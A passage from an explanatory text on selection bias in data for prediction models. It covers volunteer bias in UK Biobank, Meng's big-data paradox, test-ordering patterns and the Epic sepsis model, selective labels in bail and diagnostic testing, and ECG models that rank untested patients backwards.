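The same filter barely changed the results for obesity. A five-unit increase in BMI was associated with 10% higher odds of a tear in every design. About 40% of controls were obese whether or not they had scans, perhaps because obesity is less closely associated than diabetes with the other conditions that lead to a scan.

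### Who volunteers

Research volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so data about them are skewed in the opposite direction. The best-studied case is UK Biobank, which has supplied data for more than 3,200 research papers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the participants with census records for the same ages and areas. Only 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census, even though participants were about three and a half years older on average. Participants were also more likely to own their homes (90% compared with 74%) and half as likely to be unemployed.

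Van Alten and colleagues then calculated 21 simple associations in both the census and UK Biobank. All 21 differed, and some had opposite signs. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank they were about half a point less likely, presumably because few older people in poor health volunteered.

The evidence on deaths is more mixed. An earlier comparison of UK Biobank with national health surveys concluded that volunteer bias had little effect on the links between risk factors and death. When van Alten and colleagues reweighted the participants to resemble the people invited, most associations between lifestyle and death changed only slightly, but the association with exercise was an exception. Before reweighting, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of people who did more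 than 7.5 hours a week. After reweighting, they died at 2.03 times the rate.

Volunteering affects genetic research too. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* notes that sex appears to be slightly heritable through genes outside the sex chromosomes in UK Biobank and in data from the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which both rely on volunteers. This does not happen in datasets that enrol people more passively. No known biological mechanism would make men and women differ in these genes, so the likely explanation is that some of them affect who volunteers, and do so differently in men and women. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, estimated this false heritability at 2.1%. After they reweighted the participants to match a national health survey, it was 1.2% and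 no longer clearly different from zero.

Schoeler and colleagues also measured how much reweighting changed genetic correlations, which describe how much the genetic influences on two traits overlap. The average change was 0.07 and the largest 0.31. The correlation between BMI and smoking fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Only 5 of the 153 changes were statistically significant, partly because reweighting makes estimates less precise, and none of those 5 reversed the correlation's sign. Education, diet and smoking were among the traits most affected. Changes were smaller for physical and molecular traits such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers warn against applying their weights elsewhere, since biobanks built from health registries tend to have too many old and sick people instead of too few.

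### What Delphi-2M inherited

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the medical histories of about 403,000 UK Biobank participants. It works like a language model, with diagnoses in place of words, and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and death. They also found several signs of selection in the model's predictions.

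UK Biobank could recruit only people who were still alive, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. But their histories go back to birth, so the training data include decades in which nobody died. This makes the mortality estimates too low at those ages. It also affects the rates of cancers and other deadly diseases, because people who died of them before recruitment are missing. Shmatko and colleagues add that the sudden appearance of deaths after recruitment can make whatever staff recorded at that visit look like a cause of those deaths.

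The participants' diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants themselves, but UK Biobank did not have every source for every person. Delphi-2M learned these gaps as if they were differences in health. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates on average ten times higher for people who already have some other hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rates are eight times higher. Some of the difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of these associations are artefacts of the incomplete data.

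Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the observed ones among participants held back from training, but those people had also volunteered and survived to recruitment. A more independent test used Danish national registry data on 1.93 million people. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a later period of UK Biobank, and the Danish data lacked the BMI, smoking and alcohol information that the model normally uses. The model's ranking of people by risk therefore carried over fairly well, though its predicted rates could still be wrong for Danes.

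### Why a bigger file does not help

Half a million people may seem too many to be badly wrong about something as simple as how common poor health is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in such an average. Take a population in which each person has an outcome *Y* and a selection indicator S, and let *f* be the fraction of people in the file. The average of *Y* in the file equals the population average of S × *Y*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *Y* leaves the covariance of S and *Y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). So

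average in the file − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of *Y*, and ρ is the correlation between being in the file and having a high value of *Y*. The formula assumes only that the recorded values are accurate. The number of records matters only through *f*, the share of the population they cover. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around one divided by the square root of the population size. When people select themselves, ρ can be larger.

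We can measure how informative a biased dataset is by finding the size of a random sample with the same typical error. That size is roughly σ², the variance of the quantity being measured, divided by the squared error. UK Biobank's figure for poor health was 4.9 percentage points too low. With a true share of 9.3%, σ² is 0.093 × 0.907, or about 0.084, and dividing by 0.049² gives 35. For this question, half a million volunteers are about as informative as 35 people chosen at random. The error comes from a correlation of only about −0.04 between volunteering and being in poor health.

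In an even more extreme example, from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it in a large survey. With a correlation that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as informative as 400 random ones. Nobody can detect this problem from the file alone, because everyone in it has S = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. Measuring ρ requires knowing the true average from another source.

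COVID-19 vaccination provided such a check, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared those counts with estimates from three surveys. The largest, Delphi–Facebook (no relation to Delphi-2M), had about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14 points, and an Axios–Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses overestimated it by 4.2. Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a random sample of addresses and given internet access to members who lacked it.

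Harvard (2021) gives the Delphi–Facebook estimate as 70%, against a true figure of 53%. By the calculation above, the survey's quarter of a million answers were about as accurate as nine random ones, which fits Bradley and colleagues' estimate of fewer than ten for April. The usual margin of error for a sample that size is only about 0.2 points either way. The CDC's count could also be off, but a 5% error in it would still leave the survey wrong by at least 14 points.

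The error also varied by state, which distorted comparisons between states. In March, the two big surveys' rankings of states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with the CDC's, though they agreed much better by May. Delphi–Facebook was off partly because it had too few people without college degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and was still far off. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average and one with 2,700 was off by 14.

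Meng's formula applies to averages. A predicted risk is an average over people with the same inputs, so the formula applies within each such group. If sick and well people in a group are not equally likely to be recorded, the model estimates the wrong risk for that group, and adding more records selected in the same way only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

### When a narrow sample is good enough

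A very unrepresentative sample can still suit a particular purpose. UK Biobank is a poor guide to how many people are in ill health, but reweighting it barely changed many genetic results for physical traits. Results from the scanned controls at Vanderbilt were misleading for diabetes but consistent for obesity.

Some epidemiologists argue that studies of cause and effect don't need representative samples. Van Alten and colleagues agree that unrepresentative samples can work if the study's design makes the exposure unrelated to participants' other characteristics, as random assignment does, but they argue that exposures in observational data rarely meet that condition.

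The choice of setting can reduce the problem in health records. Weiskopf and colleagues recommend using primary care records rather than a specialist clinic's for the gout question, because having either disease changes a person's chance of seeing a family doctor much less than their chance of seeing a rheumatologist. They also expect less bias in countries with universal health care, and in US systems that provide both primary and specialist care, such as the Veterans Affairs hospitals, but they had not measured how much less.

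Requiring a test result can also be harmless if doctors routinely give the test to everyone in the group. Ueland and colleagues cite eye and kidney checks for people with diabetes as an example. Even then, they advise checking whether patients who keep those appointments differ from patients who miss them.

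## What gets measured and written down

Even for people who are in the records, the data include only the measurements that somebody decided to take. Doctors order many tests because something worries them, so the existence of a test is evidence about the patient. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, call this informative presence. Informative observation extends the idea over time, because when and how often staff take a measurement reflects how the patient is doing. In intensive care, a patient with high and unstable blood glucose gets many more glucose readings than one whose glucose is steady.

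Nobody meant to fill the blanks in such a record, so they differ from ordinary missing data, like a lost test result. They are also gaps in a model's inputs, which cause different problems from gaps in the outcomes it learns to predict.

Researchers can mistake patterns in how data is collected for biology. Glucose records from critically ill patients once seemed to show a 24-hour rhythm in how the body controls glucose. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff sampling sicker patients more often.

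### A normal result at 4 am

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the results of laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in a single year. After adjustment for age, sex and race, merely having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were associated with better survival, and they included some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

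For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind.

For example, of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even if their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%), because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival was lower still, at 78.9%, for patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test. Inpatients have more early-morning tests than other patients, but adjusting for this removed only some of the difference.

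Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models of one test at a time to compare the value of timing and results. Their figures don't show that timing would predict better than a full set of results in a model built for use.

### Why some diagnoses appear more often

Diagnostic codes depend on the habits of whoever enters them. In *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records*, Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023) counted how often the code for a long-term condition appeared again after diagnosis, across 7.7 million new diagnoses in 3.1 million patients in England. Repeated codes matter because some models treat a patient's codes like the words of a sentence, and a recurring code can look like a more active illness.

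English family practices get about 10% of their funding from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays them for meeting targets in the care of certain chronic conditions, such as reviewing patients regularly. Conditions in the scheme averaged 1.03 further codes a year, compared with 0.32 for other conditions. The payments probably don't account for the whole gap, since the scheme covers diseases like diabetes that need regular check-ups anyway.

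Practices also differed greatly in how often they repeated codes, and the age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation of their patients explained little of the difference. Those that often repeated codes for conditions in the scheme did so for other conditions too (a correlation of 0.88). A patient who moved to such a practice could therefore appear to get sicker. Coding also fell during the pandemic, so conditions diagnosed in 2019 had 21% fewer codes in their second year than conditions diagnosed in 2015. Beaney and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from patients seeking more or less care and how much from the way staff coded it.

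### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software, released a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic trained the model, a logistic regression, on records from three health care organizations. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has had antibiotics.

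The label depended on clinicians too. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at Michigan, pointed out that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

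Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan, using only scores from before the onset of sepsis and a definition closer to the official ones. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of them had sepsis.

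Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, partly over the score at which the researchers counted an alert. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and the model had already missed two-thirds of them. It would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. Singh disagreed with Epic's definition of sepsis and of when sepsis begins, though he did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

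A model can score a patient before the onset of sepsis but after a doctor has started treating it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for orders that suggest a doctor suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation fails. Their data covered 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then evaluated the model's scores over three periods.

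| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most because it covers the only stage when an alert could warn staff of sepsis they didn't already suspect. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a patient flagged at that stage was no more likely to have it than the average patient.

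The fall to 0.47 has more than one cause. Earlier predictions have less data to draw on. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate this effect from the Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

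The scoring method may also have contributed to the AUROC dropping below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the period, and a longer period gives more chances for a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission.

### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different algorithm and a research definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The first version's accuracy had varied between hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The second version lets each health system retrain the model on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, though more than 100 organizations still had the first.

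The new version did much better in a test on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the onset of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

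The second version also depends on what staff measure. Its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital system without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89. It did not drop when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. This exception matters because lactate was most often the first order in Kamran and colleagues' data. A measure that rises when sepsis is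 more common also went up in the lactate analysis, so part of the drop may reflect a change in which patients were compared.

Both studies apply Sepsis-3 to records by looking for patients who had both a culture and antibiotics, so they count anyone whose sepsis nobody suspected as not having had it. The studies therefore show how early the model can predict sepsis that clinicians went on to treat, but not whether it finds cases they would have missed.

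Measured performance also depends on what is counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, first gave each patient a single score, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of their whole stay. This produced an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the version of the model without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues, who had retrained theirs, got an AUROC of 0.84 when they tested individual predictions with the same eight-hour window.

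Whether patients do better matters more than a model's accuracy. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares 86,884 hospital stays before one health system began showing staff the Epic scores with 14,254 stays in the four months after. The researchers trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened in the later one without the scores. In the later period, the death rate was 1.21% (1.82% expected), the rate of long stays was 5.56% (7.95% expected), and antibiotic use was 43.5% (47.0% expected).

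This is encouraging, especially the fall in antibiotic use, since a common fear is that false alarms lead to needless treatment. But the drop in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. It equals a third of all inpatient deaths, and sepsis contributes to about that share. Something else probably changed between the two periods, or the expected figures were too high. Those figures came from models trained on older records, so a change in how staff ordered tests or coded illnesses could have made them inaccurate.

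An earlier before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death among sepsis patients after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that alerts may lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve. The 2026 study avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients.

### Should a model use the ordering pattern?

Some researchers think doctors' ordering habits are too informative to leave out of a model. Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider using them. The simplest way is to add an input that is 1 if a patient has had a test and 0 if not.

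Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, used data from 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea to predict which patients on ordinary wards would soon die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A model using only age and five vital signs had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised it to 0.849. The orders were informative because lactate was missing for over 80% of patients who stayed stable and for only 7% of those who deteriorated.

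They also tested imputation, which fills in missing results with plausible values. Their company's existing early-warning score treats a missing result as normal and had an AUROC of 0.918. Filling the blanks with values typical of patients who did have the test lowered it to 0.883, and a more sophisticated imputation method lowered it to 0.827. Under the simpler method, stable patients' average risk score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 because the filled-in values came from patients whom a doctor had been worried enough to test.

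Part of the gain from the ordering pattern may be circular, however, because nearly half of the events in the study were transfers to intensive care, which clinicians decide on. A model that learns which patients worry doctors will be good at predicting those decisions. Ward staff also already know which tests they ordered, so predictions based on those orders may tell them little new.

The other objection is that the pattern holds only while doctors' testing habits stay the same. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 200 deteriorate, compared with 8 of the other 800. A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested will predict a 20% risk for tested patients and 1% for the rest, with an AUROC of 0.83. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on admission, and patients' health stays the same, the true average risk will still be 4.8%, but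 the model will predict 20% for all 1,000 patients and its AUROC will fall to 0.5.

*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) simulated this with 20,000 artificial patients, about half of whom lacked a useful measurement. A model with an added input for whether the measurement existed had an AUROC of 0.699, higher than the 0.663 it would have had with complete data. Its AUROC fell to 0.541 on new patients whose measurements were missing at random. When every new patient had the measurement, its AUROC fell only to 0.663, but it overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average.

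A successful model could cause such a change itself. Groenwold's example is a score for heart disease risk that treats a missing cholesterol test as a good sign. Once doctors learn that cholesterol matters to the score, they may test more people, and a missing test will no longer indicate the same risk. He thinks this is less likely if the model runs inside the record system and doctors don't see its inputs. An alert can also change doctors' habits directly, by prompting a lactate order that then becomes an input to the next score.

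The case for using ordering patterns is therefore strongest when a model only has to forecast, for instance to plan staffing, in a hospital with stable routines, and weakest when the model is an alarm meant to make doctors notice something new. Developers can measure how much a model depends on these patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), for example, includes control analyses for this purpose.

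### Tests that only some patients have

A related problem arises when a model needs a result that exists only for patients someone chose to test. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, analyses pairs of nested models, in which the larger model uses all the inputs of the smaller one plus another. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation comes in such a pair. The smaller version uses age, sex and a blood measure of kidney function that most patients have. The larger version adds a urine test that doctors often order only when they see a reason to, so developers can build or check this version only on patients who had the test.

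Whether the results hold for everyone else depends on what prompted the test. If doctors decide whom to test using only the smaller model's inputs, both models will be right for the whole population. If doctors also respond to signs of disease outside those inputs, and the extra test helps to predict the outcome, the smaller model will generally be wrong when trained on tested patients. The larger model will be right only if its inputs, including the test result, capture everything those signs revealed about the patient's risk.

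In a hypothetical group of 1,000 intensive care patients with identical inputs to the smaller model, 30% of those with high lactate die, compared with 5% of those with normal lactate. Doctors measure lactate in the 250 who have mottled skin, a sign the model does not include.

| | Tested | Not tested | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| With high lactate | 125 | 75 | 200 |
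| Risk of death | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The smaller model, trained on the tested patients, predicts a 17.5% risk for all 1,000, 7.5 points too high. The larger model correctly predicts 30% or 5% for anyone whose lactate is known. If mottled skin raised the risk of death even among people with the same lactate, the larger model would be wrong too.

Imputation doesn't solve the problem. Half of the tested patients have high lactate, so a developer who fills in the missing results from the tested group will assign high lactate to half of the untested patients too. Only a tenth of them have it. The larger model will then predict an average risk of 17.5% for the untested patients, which is 10 points too high. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the error is 7.5 points, the same as the smaller model's. Delord proves that the two errors are always equal when developers impute this way.

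He also suggests that developers check whether other recorded signs, such as symptoms, help predict who had the test among patients with the same model inputs. If they do, doctors were probably responding to something the smaller model leaves out. Finding that tested patients are older or have worse vital signs is not enough, because the model already takes those into account. The check can only use recorded signs. If the doctors never recorded the mottled skin, the developer could not find out from the file why they tested those 250 patients.

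## Outcomes known only for people someone chose to test or approve

In the lactate example, doctors tested only 250 of the 1,000 patients, but the hospital knew which of the 1,000 had died. Often, though, the model should predict the test result itself, and then the file has inputs for everyone but labels only for those tested. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes known only for cases that an earlier decision-maker chose to test, release, approve or investigate.

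When outcomes are known only for people who were approved, wrongful refusals stay hidden. A bank finds out if a borrower defaults, but nobody learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Likewise, nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have come to trial. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that seeing only one kind of mistake may push decision-makers to be harsher than they should be.

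Selection also means that a model trained on such cases estimates the chance of an outcome among people whom a human had already singled out, written P(*y* | *x*, S=1), as De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

### Verification bias in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers met this problem long before machine learning researchers did, when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on what medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when only some of the people who take a cheap test go on to have the definitive one.

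Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have cancer. The test is positive for 60 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without, so it catches 60% of cancers and clears 90% of people without cancer. Doctors then biopsy all 150 people who test positive, but only one in ten of the 850 who test negative. Those 85 biopsies find 4 of the 40 cancers that the test missed. A researcher who looks only at people who had a biopsy will count 64 cancers, 60 of them with a positive test, and conclude that the test catches 94% of cancers. The test will also seem to clear only 47% of people without cancer (81 of 171).

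The error is easy to correct if doctors chose the 85 people without regard to anything that predicts cancer. Their biopsies find 4 cancers, which scales up to 40 among all 850 people with a negative test, and the researcher recovers the true figure of 60%. But doctors may have picked people who looked unwell, and so found 12 cancers instead of 4. The same correction then gives 120 missed cancers, and the test seems to catch only a third of all cancers. The researcher can't tell which happened if nobody recorded who looked unwell.

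### What judges see and the file omits

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for machine learning, using bail as an example. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A court can see whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released them.

Judges also see things that the file omits. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. A relative has come to court with 400 of them, and 10% of these would miss their trial if released. Of the other 600, 40% would, so the true rate for all 1,000 is 28%. If the judge releases all 400 defendants who have a relative present and 100 of the others, 80 of the 500 people released will miss their trial, and a model trained only on those 500 will predict a 16% risk for every defendant with this file.

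That prediction is right for the people the judge released, but the true risk for the 500 people in jail is 40%. A court that used the model to release everyone with a predicted risk below 20% would let out all 1,000, and 280 of them would miss their trial, not the 160 it expected.

### Comparing a model with judges by contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues also proposed a method, called contraction, for comparing a model with human judges without guessing what people in jail would have done if released. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

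Say a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 miss their trial. The strict one releases 700, of whom 112 do. A researcher starts with the lenient judge's 900 releases, because the outcome is known for every one of them, and has the model rank them by risk. The researcher then removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had sent them to jail. This leaves 700 people, as many as the strict judge released. If 90 of the 200 had missed their trial, 90 such people remain, compared with the strict judge's 112. With the same number of people in jail, the model has prevented 22 more missed trials. (Removing 200 people at random would have left about 140, so the strict judge did better than chance.)

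This comparison is fair because cases are randomly assigned to judges. If the strict judge had received more serious cases, the 112 might reflect the cases and not the judge's choices. The judges must also differ in leniency, because the method can only move from more releases to fewer. It cannot show what would happen if the court released 95% of defendants when no judge has released more than 90%.

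Contraction is also limited because it tests the model in combination with the lenient judge. The 100 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout. A model working alone might have released some of them, and their outcomes are unknown. This matters less when the judge is more lenient.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, along with other methods, to estimate what a model could achieve in bail decisions. In one policy simulation, following the model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They also considered whether judges might be pursuing another goal, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequities. In their results, every category of crime fell,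 including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Those effects are large, but they are maximums from a simulation. A policy that keeps the jailing rate fixed but changes who is jailed must release some people whom judges detained. Nobody observed what those people would have done if released, so any estimate of the policy's effects depends on an assumption about them. Contraction avoids this assumption, but only for rules that jail more people than the most lenient judges do.

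In a later study of New York City judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### When the data allow only a range

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. He credits recent work with clarifying and improving the heuristics researchers had been using. One question in this work is how much we can learn from differences between judges using only assumptions we have good reason to believe.

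In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) classify contraction as a heuristic method. They treat the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether we see an outcome but is unrelated to the person's underlying risk. Random assignment of judges meets this condition, but it isn't enough to calculate the true risk exactly. That requires the further assumption that, among people with the same recorded inputs, the difference the judge makes to a person's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk.

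If the assumption holds, a simple formula gives the share of all defendants who would miss their trial. With two judges, it is the difference in recorded missed trials divided by the difference in releases. For the two judges above, that is (180 − 112) / (900 − 700), or 34%. This is impossible, because 180 of the people the lenient judge released missed their trials, and even if all 100 people that judge jailed would have done the same, the total would be 280, or 28%. The formula fails because the defendants on whom the judges disagree are riskier than average, as we would expect if judges have some ability to judge risk.

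Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong". Without the extra assumption, the data here only place the true share between 18% and 28%, depending on what the 100 would have done. The strict judge's records alone would have given a range of 11% to 41%. Chen and colleagues then train a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case that such a range permits. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives similar ranges for a model's measured performance. These ranges narrow as the researcher assumes more about how people were selected.

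A range can be enough to settle a practical question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies whether an organization could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate, fairer, or both. This matters legally in the United States, where an employer may not use a selection method that disadvantages a protected group, even one that serves a business need, if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

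They define a frontier using three quantities: the error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other improves one of these without worsening another. When outcomes are missing and we know nothing about why, many frontiers are consistent with the data. Liu and colleagues characterize this set of frontiers for a common pair of measures, where accuracy is the share of correct predictions and fairness means giving favourable decisions to equal shares of both groups. This measure of fairness depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes don't affect it.

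Sometimes the current algorithm is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single replacement that is then certain to be more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The accuracy part can be illustrated with 100 defendants who have identical files. If a court released 80 of them and 70 came to trial, an algorithm that predicts that all 100 will stay away is wrong about at least 70. A replacement that predicts that all 100 will come is wrong about at most 30. If the court had released only 50 and 40 of those came, the number who would come if all were released could be anywhere from 40 to 90, and neither algorithm would be certain to be more accurate.

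To identify a single frontier, Liu and colleagues have to assume that selection depended only on recorded attributes and that everyone had some chance of being selected. The first assumption would fail if judges were influenced by seeing a defendant's relatives in the courtroom and the data didn't record their presence.

### Heart tracings that ranked patients backwards

In the bail example, the model's predictions were too low, but selective labels can also reverse a ranking. Schubert and colleagues describe how this can happen in emergency care and report evidence that it did.

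Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. To confirm the diagnosis, they must perform cardiac catheterization, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Only a small share of patients undergo the procedure. Schubert and colleagues used data from the emergency department of an urban US teaching hospital, where 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days and 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

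The researchers further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Then they applied the models to the untested patients. Because no one knew the state of those patients' arteries, the researchers checked the scores against outcomes over the next 30 days, mainly whether the patient had a major adverse cardiovascular event.

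| AUROC | Catheterized: stent or bypass | Untested: cardiovascular event | Untested: death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models ranked catheterized patients fairly well. Among untested patients, they tended to give higher scores to those who stayed well than to those who had an event or died.

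Schubert and colleagues explain this by dividing cases of the disease into two kinds. Some leave signs on the ECG and become more common as the tracing looks more abnormal. Others leave no signs, so in the whole population they are equally common whatever the tracing looks like. A model can't predict these hidden cases, and if everyone had the definitive test, they would only make its predictions less precise.

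But doctors also respond to symptoms and blood tests that the model never sees. Let *a* be the chance that someone with hidden disease gets the definitive test, and *b* the chance for someone without it, both among people with the same ECG. By Bayes' rule,

odds of hidden disease among the tested = true odds × *a* / *b*

odds of hidden disease among the untested = true odds × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

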